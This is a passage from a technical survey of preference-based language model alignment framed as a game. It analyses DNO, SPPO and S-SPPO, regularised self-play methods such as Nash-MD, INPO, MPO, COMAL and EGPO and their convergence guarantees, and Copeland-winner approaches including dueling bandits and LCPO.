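The DNO loss needs each response's win rate against the current policy, which takes many comparisons. The version that Rosset and colleagues ran on language models avoids most of them. In each round it does the following:

1. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt (five by default), and a stronger model, GPT-4 in their experiments, supplies one more.
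2. The stronger model scores all the responses on a scale from 0 to 6.
3. The algorithm keeps only pairs whose scores differ by a large margin.
4. It trains the policy on those pairs with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference policy.

This is DPO repeated on fresh data. The argument for using the DPO loss is that when one response is far better than the other, the target $\sigma(d^*)$ should be close to one, and the DNO loss then reduces to $-\log \sigma(d_\pi)$. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the algorithm from its published description, points out that this does not follow directly, because win rates lie between 0 and 1, so $d^*$ is at most 1 and the target is at most $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Rosset and colleagues therefore multiply the rewards by a constant and adjust the step size to compensate.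 This leaves the exact update unchanged, but the network needs more data to learn it. To avoid needing a very large constant, they keep only large-margin pairs. Tsai and colleagues reply that a large gap on a 0-to-6 scale isn't necessarily a large gap in win rate, and nobody has measured how well the two agree.

Replacing the exact DNO loss with the DPO loss changes the training target. With the exact loss, the gap between A and B stops growing when $d_\pi$ reaches 0.12. The DPO loss on a fixed pair keeps falling however large the gap becomes, so the win rates no longer determine the size of the step. The algorithm therefore no longer follows the exponential update, and the regret bound no longer applies.

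The theory handles cycles because the reward of a response changes as the policy changes. Once the policy plays A often, for example, C becomes more valuable. A score that depends only on the prompt and the response doesn't change with the policy, so training on it is ordinary reward maximisation, not a game. The scores in practical DNO might be partly relative, because the annotator sees all the candidates for a prompt together. In one of Tsai and colleagues' runs, the average score that GPT-4o gave its own responses fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over three rounds as the trained model's responses improved, although GPT-4o's responses did not change between rounds. But each round used different prompts, and the later ones may have been harder.

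The training also relies on GPT-4o's responses, so it is not pure self-play. In the first round of Tsai and colleagues' two main runs, GPT-4o's response was preferred in 51% and 67% of the selected pairs, so much of the early signal trained the model to imitate a stronger one. That share fell to 28% and 23% by the third round. Tsai and colleagues point out that they did not test cyclic preferences or the average of the policies, which is the only policy for which the theory guarantees a von Neumann winner. Practical DNO may still be a good way to train a model, but its results provide little evidence about whether aiming for the von Neumann winner helps.

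### When the judge sees differences that are not there

SPPO stays closer to the theory by using a pairwise judge, but it treats the judge's probabilities as accurate. Chen and colleagues examined PairRM, the 0.4-billion-parameter preference model that Wu and colleagues used, and found that it often strongly prefers one of two responses with nearly the same meaning. Since SPPO fits win rates as numerical targets, these preferences push the model hard to separate responses that barely differ in quality. In a single comparison with $\eta = 1000$, a 95% win probability sets a target of $1000 \times (0.95 - 0.5) = 450$ for the winner's log-ratio, whether the other response is wrong or merely a paraphrase.

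Their method, S-SPPO, first shrinks the verdict according to how similar the responses are. A small separate network converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning. Let $S$ be the cosine similarity of the two vectors, with negative values set to zero. The corrected probability is

$$P_c(y,y') = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\left(P(y,y') - \tfrac12\right).$$

If $S = 0.9$, a 95% verdict becomes 54.5%, and if the two vectors are identical, the result is a tie. A mistaken similarity score can weaken a useful signal, for example when two mathematical answers differ only in a minus sign, but it can't reverse the verdict.

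Since $S$ is symmetric, $P_c(y,y')$ and $P_c(y',y)$ still add up to one, so the game remains symmetric and the self-play argument applies to it. As long as no similarity is exactly 1, the majority preference between each pair of responses stays the same, so a Condorcet winner remains one. When there is no Condorcet winner, the correction can change the von Neumann winner because it reduces some preference margins more than others.

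Chen and colleagues' proof of symmetry covers this pairwise form, but their code uses a shortcut. It samples five responses, picks the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and shrinks both of their average win rates based only on how similar those two are to each other. If the two resemble each other but not the other three responses, the shortcut also discards most of the information from the judge's comparisons with those three.

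The second part of S-SPPO adds a penalty when the policy's internal representations of the winner and the loser are similar. Chen and colleagues worry that weaker targets would otherwise let the network represent different responses in nearly the same way. The penalty conflicts with the first part, which treats paraphrases as equals, and they found that a heavy penalty hurts performance, perhaps because two good answers to the same prompt should have similar representations. They prove that a penalty with a small weight $\lambda$ has little effect on the game, since a rival can beat the resulting equilibrium at most $\tfrac12 + 2\lambda M$ of the time, where $M$ is the largest size the penalty can have. With their setting of $\lambda = 1$ and representations of unit length, for which $M = 1$, this limit is 250%, which is uninformative because a win rate can't exceed 100%.

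The empirical results are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues trained two open models for three rounds on about 60,000 prompts and compared them with SPPO. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after each round:

| Benchmark | SPPO | S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|
| **AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo** | 31.7%, 35.2%, 38.8% | 31.3%, 37.1%, 41.0% |
| **Arena-Hard, win rate on difficult open-ended questions** | 31.0%, 30.1%, 29.8% | 30.0%, 30.6%, 31.5% |
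| **MT-Bench, average score out of 10 in two-turn conversations** | 8.01, 7.97, 7.93 | 8.03, 8.21, 8.22 |

SPPO improved on the first benchmark but declined slightly on the other two, whereas S-SPPO improved on all three. S-SPPO also finished ahead on all three with the other model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, but there SPPO had not declined from round to round. The differences are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and Tsai and colleagues put the standard error of an uncorrected win rate on it at up to 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues also took their SPPO results from Wu and colleagues' paper or released models, so the comparison is between training runs by different teams. S-SPPO's answers were about 11% longer, and correcting for length reduced its lead on AlpacaEval from 6.7 points to 2.2.

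A more direct test removed each part of the method in turn and used a different judge model to score the answers. Plain SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.8%. The representation penalty alone raised it to 45.2%, the similarity correction alone to 46.2%, and both together to 47.5%. This supports the view that overconfident verdicts on similar answers do some harm. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the test on the other two benchmarks, so it doesn't show that such verdicts caused SPPO's decline there. They expect better judges to reduce the problem but not remove it, and large judges need a lot of compute in self-play, which requires many comparisons for each prompt.

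## Regularised games and convergence of the final model

The convergence results for self-play concern the average of all the policies that training produces, but developers normally deploy only the last one. They could deploy the average by keeping every policy and picking one at random for each prompt. This is feasible after three rounds, but after thousands of updates it would mean storing thousands of language models. Researchers have therefore looked for methods whose last policy is close to the von Neumann winner.

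### Why the last policy circles

The one-step example from the previous section, a cycle of 80% wins whose von Neumann winner plays each response a third of the time, continues as follows:

| Round | Policy (A, B, C) | Average of all policies so far (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| **10** | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | 0.49, 0.21, 0.29 |
| **20** | 0.16, 0.32, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.22, 0.41 |
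| **30** | 0.21, 0.60, 0.19 | 0.30, 0.31, 0.39 |
| **40** | 0.58, 0.29, 0.13 | 0.33, 0.35, 0.32 |

Over 39 updates the policy circles the von Neumann winner once, favouring A, then C, then B, then A again. It ends about 1.5 times as far from the winner as it began. A rival that always answers C beats the first policy 56% of the time and the fortieth 59% of the time. No rival beats the average of the forty policies more than 50.8% of the time.

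The policy cannot spiral inwards in this example. Write $\pi^*$ for the von Neumann winner and measure the distance to it by KL divergence. One exponential update changes this distance by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t) = \log Z_t - \eta\,P(\pi^*,\pi_t).$$

Every response in the cycle ties with the von Neumann winner, so $P(\pi^*,\pi_t)$ is always one half. Since $\log Z_t$ is never below $\eta/2$, the distance never shrinks. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't reverse it. If a Condorcet winner exists, it beats every other policy more than half the time, and the last policy approaches it when the steps are small enough. Circling is therefore a problem only when the winner is a mixture.

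### A penalty for both players

Munos and colleagues make the last policy converge by adding a KL penalty to the game. Write $\mu$ for the reference policy and $\tau$ for the strength of the penalty. A policy $\pi$ playing against $\pi'$ now scores

$$P_\tau(\pi,\pi') = P(\pi,\pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\mu).$$

Each player's score falls as its own policy diverges from the reference policy and rises as the opponent's policy does. The two scores still sum to one, so the game stays symmetric.

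Against a fixed opponent, this is the standard RLHF objective with the win rate as the reward, so the exact solution given earlier is the best reply. At the equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself:

$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \propto \mu(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y,\pi^*_\tau)/\tau\big).$$

Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one policy satisfies this equation, but that policy is generally not the von Neumann winner. In the example, if the reference policy has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the solution with $\tau = 0.1$ is about 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34, and always answering C beats it 54.7% of the time. With $\tau = 0.01$, this falls to 50.5%.

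In general, the equilibrium scores at least one half against any rival $\rho$ in the regularised game, so

$$P(\rho,\pi^*_\tau) \leq \tfrac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu).$$

A rival whose divergence from the reference policy is 10 can therefore win at most 51% of the time if $\tau = 0.001$, but with $\tau = 0.1$ the formula gives no guarantee.

In return, as in standard RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy close to responses that the preference model can judge reliably.

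### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm for this game, Nash-MD, changes the exponential update in two steps:

1. Form a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, $\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}$. This averages their log-probabilities. For example, if $\eta\tau = 0.1$, a response with probability 1% under the current policy and 0.01% under the reference policy gets about 0.63% before rescaling.
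2. Apply the exponential update to this mixture, using win rates against the mixture instead of the current policy: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\,\exp(\eta\,P(y,\pi_t^\mu))$.

The first step supplies the inward pull that the plain update lacks. Munos and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) \leq (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_t) + 2\eta^2.$$

The pull is proportional to $\eta$ and the error from taking a finite step is proportional to $\eta^2$, so with small steps the pull is larger than the error until the policy is near the equilibrium. With a fixed step size, a distance of up to $2\eta/\tau$ can remain. In the simulations in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025), Nash-MD's error indeed fell steadily and then levelled off.

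If the step size shrinks as $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, the distance after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. This bound does not depend on the number of responses or on how rare the rarest one is, but it is loose. With $\tau = 0.1$ it equals $800/(T+1)$, while the reference policy is never further than $1/(2\tau) = 5$ from the equilibrium. For about the first 160 updates, the bound therefore guarantees no improvement over the reference policy.

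Sampling exactly from the mixture is also difficult because it requires rescaling probabilities over every possible text. Munos and colleagues therefore sample from an approximation, which the theorem does not cover. In their summarisation experiments, training against a mixture with a modest share of the reference policy worked better than pure self-play, although they had not tuned each method separately.

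### Online IPO and INPO

Changing the opponent in Nash-MD's second step from the mixture to the current policy gives online mirror descent, the usual no-regret algorithm for a game with a penalty:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y,\pi_t)\big).$$

A language model can sample from its current policy directly, which makes this update more practical. Calandriello and colleagues' online IPO, from 2024, is a version for neural networks. It draws two responses from the current policy, asks for one comparison, and minimises

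$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\mu(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\mu(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The formula contains no win rates, but they emerge on average. Each response meets opponents drawn from the current policy, and a win pushes its log-ratio up as strongly as a loss pushes it down. The average push therefore depends on how far the response's win rate is from one half. The pushes balance when the log-ratios of any two responses differ by $1/\tau$ times the difference in their win rates, which is the equation for the regularised equilibrium. IPO-MD is a variant that draws the responses from a geometric mixture, as Nash-MD does, and so has the same difficulty with sampling.

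*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) turns mirror descent into a series of separate training rounds. INPO uses the same squared loss but measures log-ratios from the mixture $\pi_t^{1-\eta\tau}\mu^{\eta\tau}$ instead of $\mu$, and replaces $1/(2\tau)$ with $\eta/2$. The loss's only minimum is the exact mirror descent update. INPO needs one comparison per pair, whereas SPPO's loss requires an estimate of each response's win rate. The same group later calculated that estimating one response's win rate to within 0.1 would take more than 100 comparisons. INPO's single comparisons are still noisy, but training averages the noise across many pairs and prompts.

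The argument requires both responses to be random draws from the current policy. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026), whose own method is described below, reports that the practical recipe samples five responses and trains on the best and the worst. This gives clearer labels, but the loss no longer matches the mirror descent update.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap between the average policy and the equilibrium shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the last policy's KL distance from the equilibrium as $1/T$. They assume that no policy during training gives any response a probability more than $e^B$ times higher or lower than the reference policy does. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this assumption, but it holds with $B = 1/\tau$ for exact updates that start from the reference policy. Each such update multiplies the differences between log-ratios by $1-\eta\tau$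 and adds at most $\eta$, so they never exceed $1/\tau$. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold for a network trained on samples.

Liu and colleagues prove a faster rate for the same exact update. With a fixed step size $\eta$ of at most $\tau/(\tau^2+0.5)$, each update multiplies the KL distance to the regularised equilibrium by at most $1-\eta\tau/2$. Researchers call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the distance falls at least linearly with the number of updates. At the largest permitted step, the bound guarantees that the distance halves within about 70 updates when $\tau = 0.1$, but only within about 6,900 when $\tau = 0.01$ and 690,000 when $\tau = 0.001$. So when the penalty is weak enough to give a strong guarantee in the original game, the bound allows very slow convergence.

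### Moving the reference policy

A developer can avoid a very weak penalty by solving a series of games with moderate penalties. After each game, the developer makes the solution the new reference policy. In the running example with $\tau = 0.1$, the strongest rival wins 56% of the time against the original reference policy, and 54.7%, 51.4%, 51.2% and 50.3% of the time against the solutions of the first four games. The penalty still stabilises each game, but it no longer keeps the final policy close to the original reference.

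Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call the reference policy a magnet. They prove that, in this scheme, mirror descent converges linearly within each game if the step size is small relative to the penalty, and that the successive solutions approach the von Neumann winner. They prove no rate for the second result, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many games to play.

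Their practical algorithm, MPO, saves memory by using the same frozen model as both the reference policy and the opponent, and replaces it with the current policy at fixed intervals. This changes the method, because while the opponent is frozen, the policy is trained towards a best reply to it rather than an equilibrium. If training between replacements were exact and complete, the new policy would be proportional to $\mu(y)\exp(P(y,\mu)/\tau)$. This is the plain exponential update with a step size of $1/\tau$, and stopping early only makes the step smaller. In a cycle like the one above, the policies would circle again.

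COMAL uses the same outer loop but solves each game with INPO, whose opponent changes at every update. Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL's last policy converges to a von Neumann winner, and that the distance to the winner never increases from one game to the next. They also prove convergence when each game is solved only approximately. They present this as an advance over MPO because, they say, MPO's proof needs exact solutions, but Wang and colleagues state that their analysis of MPO extends to approximate ones.

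A synthetic test by Liu and colleagues supports the theory. They used a cycle of three responses with win rates of 90%, 90% and 80%, for which the von Neumann winner has probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO all circled away from it. INPO converged to a different point, the equilibrium of its regularised game, and only COMAL reached the von Neumann winner.

The theorem's main assumption, however, is that some von Neumann winner gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. This holds in the three-response cycle. But a language model gives some probability to almost any text, including nonsense that loses to every sensible answer. A von Neumann winner gives such nonsense zero probability, so the theorem does not cover the typical case, although the method may still work there. The language-model experiments also moved the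 reference only once every six iterations, in runs of 18, which is far from the limit the theorem describes.

### Looking one step ahead

Plain self-play circles because each update responds to the opponent's current policy, which then changes. Extragradient methods correct for this by taking a trial step, measuring win rates against the trial policy, and using those win rates to update the original policy. In the example, the starting policy of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a KL distance of 0.0702 to the von Neumann winner. A plain update raises this distance to 0.0720, while an extragradient update without a penalty lowers it to 0.0685.

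Optimistic methods get a similar effect with fewer comparisons by using one round's win rates as a forecast of the next round's. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply this to the original game in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* and call the method ONPO. It keeps an auxiliary policy $\pi'_t$ and updates it with the current win rates. It then takes a second step from the updated auxiliary policy to get the next policy to play, reusing the same win rates as the forecast, so each round needs only one set of comparisons.

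The average policy's error shrinks as $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rounds instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the von Neumann winner is unique, the last policy converges to it linearly, with the distance shrinking like $C^{-t}$ for some constant $C$. But the theorem guarantees only that $C$ is above 1, and if it is barely above 1, the last policy could still need an enormous number of rounds.

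Zhou and colleagues combine an extragradient step with the KL penalty in EGPO. They prove that the last policy converges linearly to the regularised equilibrium, with a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per update. Their analysis is one of the few to include noisy win rates. Noise doesn't slow convergence, but it leaves an error that further updates cannot remove. With exact win rates and a small enough penalty, the last policy also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the von Neumann winner in a number of updates that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$.

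That rate is slow when the number of possible responses, $n$, is large, because the theorem requires a step size below $1/(2n)$. With a million responses and $\tau = 0.1$, halving the distance takes about 14 million updates at the guaranteed rate, and a language model has far more than a million possible responses. Liu and colleagues' guarantee for plain mirror descent, a simpler update, does not depend on $n$, so it is better for the regularised game, at least without noise.

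EGPO has a practical advantage over INPO and ONPO because each of its updates is a single gradient step on an online IPO loss. INPO and ONPO define each new policy as the one that minimises a loss. Training finds that policy only approximately, and the errors can build up. But EGPO's loss requires pairs drawn uniformly from all responses. Most of these would be meaningless, so Zhou and colleagues instead sample from the current policy at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common.

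### Results from 2026

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) examines how much noisy feedback slows convergence in general zero-sum games. It reports that when players observe only the outcomes of their own moves, the average strategy's error can shrink as $t^{-1/2}$, but the last strategy's only as $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation, or $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability. Halving the error takes 4 times as many rounds at $t^{-1/2}$ and 16 times as many at $t^{-1/4}$. The paper's algorithm restores $t^{-1/2}$ for the last strategy when players also see their opponents' moves. This is encouraging for preference training, where the algorithm sees both responses, but the rate still depends on the number of options.

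*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that, in the regularised game, the last policy of mirror descent converges at a rate that adapts to the structure of the preferences. As far as its authors know, exponentially fast convergence for general preferences requires penalising moves away from both the previous policy and the reference policy.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) avoids training by sampling $N$ responses to a prompt from the reference policy, comparing them with one another, and solving the game among them. Its algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces linear programming with a two-step update like those above. Averaging policies is no longer a problem, because each one is a list of $N$ probabilities. However, the computation moves to deployment, where every prompt needs its own full set of pairwise comparisons.

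### The methods compared

Published comparisons of these methods sometimes conflict with the theorems. Zhou and colleagues list ONPO as having no guarantee for its last policy, although the NeurIPS version of the ONPO paper proves one. Liu and colleagues mark Nash-MD as not converging in their table, but correctly state in the text that it converges in the regularised game. The table below gives rates for exact updates, where $T$ is the number of updates. The last column gives the number of comparisons per sampled response or pair in the methods as derived, not in their practical recipes.

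| Method | Game solved | Policy that converges | Proven rate | Preference calls per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SPPO** | Original | Average | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Many per response |
| **Nash-MD** | Regularised | Last | $1/T$ | One per response |
| **Online IPO, IPO-MD** | Regularised | Last | None for the trained network | One per pair |
| **INPO** | Regularised | Average and last | $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the average; $1/T$ for the last, or linear with a small fixed step | One per pair |
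| **MPO** | Original, through a series of regularised games | Last | Linear within each game, none overall | One per response |
| **ONPO** | Original | Average and last | $1/T$ for the average; linear for the last if the winner is unique | One per pair, shared by both steps |
| **EGPO** | Regularised, or original with a tiny penalty | Last | Linear in the regularised game; roughly $1/T$ in the original, with a constant that grows with the number of responses | Four per pair, two at each step |
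| **COMAL** | Original, through a series of regularised games | Last | Linear within each game, none overall | One per pair, at every update within each game |

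## The case for a Copeland winner

SPPO, Nash-MD, COMAL and the other self-play methods are designed to find a distribution over responses, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. The Copeland rule selects the response that wins the most pairwise contests, and a developer can review that response in advance and give it to everyone. The number of contests each response wins ranks all the responses, so it can serve as a scalar reward in an ordinary RLHF pipeline. The rule also selects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, which the Borda ranking behind RLHF doesn't guarantee.

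The rule also ignores margins, which helps if the margins are unreliable. Suppose a judge model picks the majority's favourite in every pair of the earlier five-response matrix but scores every win as 60%. The Copeland winner is still response 4, but the von Neumann winner changes from an equal mixture of responses 1, 2 and 3 to an equal mixture of 1, 3 and 4.

But ignoring margins wastes information when they are accurate. People choose less consistently between options they value almost equally, so margins carry information about utility, and the von Neumann winner's guarantee on average utility depends on it. The Copeland rule also doesn't always select a single response. If three responses form a cycle and each beats every response outside it, all three have the same number of wins, and the developer needs a tie-break.

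### How a copy changes the count

Dudík and colleagues consider the Copeland rule's sensitivity to copies a major drawback. In a version of their example, A always beats B, B always beats C, C always beats A, and all three always beat five other responses. Each of the three wins six contests, so they tie as Copeland winners. The von Neumann winner gives each a probability of one third.

Now add an exact copy of A. The result depends slightly on how the rule treats the tie between A and its copy:

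| Response | Wins | Wins plus half a point per tie | Wins minus losses | Wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, and likewise its copy** | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | 7 |
| **B** | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| **C** | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

C beats the copy as well as A, so it becomes the only Copeland winner. If ties count as wins, it shares first place with A and the copy. B now also loses to the copy and is no longer a Copeland winner under any of the definitions, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The von Neumann winner still gives B and C a third each, and A and its copy share the remaining third in any proportion. No response beats this mixture more than half the time.

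The problem arises in practice because language models often produce near-duplicates. But copies of other responses can't displace a Condorcet winner, because it beats the copies too.

### How often the two winners differ

Dudík and colleagues' study of web search suggests that the Copeland and von Neumann winners are usually close. They drew random subsets of the 136 ranking functions in the Microsoft dataset. They calculated a win rate for each pair by mixing the two rankings' results and simulating the clicks of a user looking for general information on a broad topic. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew, and the researchers concluded that assuming one exists is too unreliable to be practical.

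The von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9% of the matrices, and every Copeland winner in the vast majority of them. It never mixed more than five options, and it mixed five in fewer than 0.03% of the matrices.

The 99.9% figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes all the subsets with a Condorcet winner, where the two rules have to agree. The rules also have to overlap when the top three options form a cycle and beat everything else. Still, if judgments of text followed the same pattern, the Copeland rule would nearly always select a response that has positive probability under the von Neumann winner.

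### Learning the winner from noisy comparisons

Dueling-bandit researchers have developed several algorithms for finding a Copeland winner among $K$ options when each comparison is noisy. In each round the algorithm picks two options and observes which one wins. Let $L_i$ be the number of contests that option $i$ loses according to the true win rates, and $L^*$ the number that a Copeland winner loses. The regret for comparing $i$ with $j$, as *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) defines it, is

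$$\frac{L_i + L_j - 2L^*}{2(K-1)}.$$

In the five-response matrix, response 4 loses one contest and response 5 loses three, so comparing them incurs a regret of $(1 + 3 - 2)/8 = 0.25$. An algorithm avoids further regret by comparing a Copeland winner with itself, which means it has stopped exploring.

The SAVAGE algorithm (Urvoy et al., 2013) keeps comparing a pair until its result is clear or can no longer affect the answer. According to *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018), it finds a Copeland winner with probability above $1-\delta$ using on the order of $K^2 \log(KT/\delta)$ comparisons, where $T$ is the number of rounds available.

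Settling all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs is often unnecessary, because an option can be ruled out once it has clearly lost more contests than the best option. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) presents two algorithms that use this fact. The first, CCB, keeps upper and lower estimates of every win rate, estimates how many contests the best option loses, and favours options that could still do as well. Its regret is of order $K^2 + K \log T$, so the $K^2$ part no longer grows with time. The second, SCB, is for large $K$. It restarts a variant of CCB in longer and longer phases, and its regret is of order $K \log K \log T$.

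Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, choose pairs partly at random. Each round of their algorithm, D-TS, works as follows:

1. For each pair, calculate the observed win rate and a margin of error that shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Count how many opponents each option might plausibly beat, and keep only the options with the highest count.
2. For each pair, draw a possible win rate from a beta distribution based on the wins and losses so far. The first candidate is the remaining option that beats the most opponents according to these draws.
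3. Leave out any opponent that has already clearly beaten the first candidate. Draw new win rates for the others, and pick the one with the highest drawn chance of beating the first candidate. If none of these chances is above one half, pick the first candidate itself.
4. Compare the two and record the result.

Because the draws are random, uncertain pairs still get compared. If one option has beaten another in 3 of 4 comparisons, the draw still makes it the loser 19% of the time. After 30 wins in 40, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

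Wu and Liu prove that the regret of D-TS is of order $K^2 \log T$ in general, and of order $K \log T + K^2 \log\log T$ when there is a Condorcet winner and in most practical cases without one. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* proves that regret must grow at least logarithmically in $T$ for any algorithm that does well on all problems of this kind.

Close contests take the most comparisons to settle. The number needed is on the order of $\log T$ divided by the KL divergence between the pair's win rate and a fair coin, which is about $8\log T$ for a 75% win rate, $50\log T$ for 60% and $5{,}000\log T$ for 51%. An exact tie would never be settled, so the bounds for CCB and D-TS assume no ties. The Copeland rule needs this precision because a 51% win rate counts as a full win, whereas mistaking 51% for 49% hardly changes the payoffs in the game that defines the von Neumann winner.

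These algorithms suit a fixed set of options. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) warns that D-TS may be limited to small $K$ because its regret grows quadratically. A language model can write an enormous number of responses to each prompt and rarely repeats one exactly, so developers need a reward that generalises from the responses raters have seen.

### When a linear reward overrules everyone

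Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, ask what happens when that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. This describes a reward model in which developers train only the last layer. Each response $c$ has a feature vector $x_c$, and its reward is $\theta \cdot x_c$ for some weights $\theta$. Each rater ranks all the responses according to some weights of their own. Ge and colleagues test whether the fitted reward meets two requirements:

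- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ has the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majorities in all the pairs form a single ranking, and some linear reward can produce that ranking, then the fitted reward produces it.

They prove that Bradley-Terry fails both, and so does almost any other method that minimises a convex loss on individual preferences. Their proof uses six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, note that four are enough. In this version, two thirds of raters have weights (1, 3), the other third have weights (−1, 0), and every pair is equally common in the data:

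| Response | Features | Reward for two thirds of raters | Reward for the other third | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| **B** | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| **C** | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the fitted reward ranks C above D. Although a linear reward can produce the majority's ranking of A, B, D, C, the fitted reward does not.

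Hollender and Kraiczy attribute such failures to the small weights in the fitted reward. The two groups disagree about most pairs, so large reward gaps in either direction would increase the loss, and the fit keeps the weights small. Pairs with very different features then have the most influence on the direction of the weights. C and D are the only pair on which everyone agrees, but their features are nearly the same, so that comparison has almost no influence.

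The error in this example is tiny. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.002 changes the odds between C and D by about 2%. The theorem shows that the fit doesn't guarantee either requirement, but it doesn't show whether real reward models violate them badly. Pareto optimality also fails here because the rewards are restricted to linear functions. With balanced data and a reward model that can assign any reward to each response, Bradley-Terry produces the Borda order, which always respects unanimous preferences.

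A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both requirements can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, although their example needs more responses as the degree rises. Pareto optimality can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights.

### Leximax Copeland

One way to try to avoid these failures is to fit the reward to the majority's choice in each pair, which Ge and colleagues prove achieves pairwise majority consistency. But they also prove that no rule that uses only the majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality with linear rewards. Sometimes no linear reward can satisfy every majority, and the majorities alone don't show which of them are unanimous and must be kept.

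Their solution, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO), therefore uses both the majorities and the list of unanimous pairs. It fills the places in the ranking one at a time:

1. Calculate each response's Copeland score.
2. For first place, try the responses in order of Copeland score. For each, check whether some weights put it above all the others and keep every unanimous pair in the right order. Accept the first response that passes.
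3. Keep that response in first place and fill the second place in the same way, then the third, and so on.

Each check is a linear program, which looks for weights $\theta$ such that

$$\theta \cdot (x_a - x_b) \geq 1$$

for every pair in which $a$ has to rank above $b$. Requiring a gap of 1 instead of just a positive gap makes no difference, because multiplying the weights by a large enough number turns any positive gaps into gaps of at least 1. For $m$ responses, the procedure solves at most $m(m+1)/2$ linear programs, or 5,050 for 100 responses.

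In the four-response example, A, B, D and C have Copeland scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Weights of (200, 600) give them rewards of 1000, 800, 1 and 0. These rewards satisfy every constraint, so LCPO returns the majority's ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO satisfies both requirements and two others: a response that more than half the raters rank first comes first, and a response in first place stays there if a rater moves it up. The von Neumann winner lacks a property comparable to the second, since it can give a response less probability when support for it rises. But LCPO fails separability, which requires that when groups of raters separately produce the same result, merging them produces that result too. The von Neumann winner has the corresponding property for lotteries.

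LCPO also does not determine the scale of the rewards. Weights of (2000, 6000) would satisfy the same constraints as (200, 600), but KL-penalised training would give different policies for the two, so a developer would have to choose the scale by some other method.

The guarantees also assume that some linear reward describes each rater. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and the only rater likes the middle one best. No linear reward can put the middle response first, so LCPO can't fill even the first place. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that testing the assumption requires collecting complete rankings.

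### Building the count into a loss function

Without the linear restriction, ordinary Bradley-Terry training can produce the Copeland order. As shown earlier, a fit to balanced data ranks responses by their total win rate. If developers first replace each win rate with 1 for a majority win and 0 for a loss, the total becomes the number of contests won. A small penalty on large rewards keeps them finite. Nasipuri and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Xiao and colleagues that weights the Bradley-Terry loss by majority in this way and so implements the Copeland rule.

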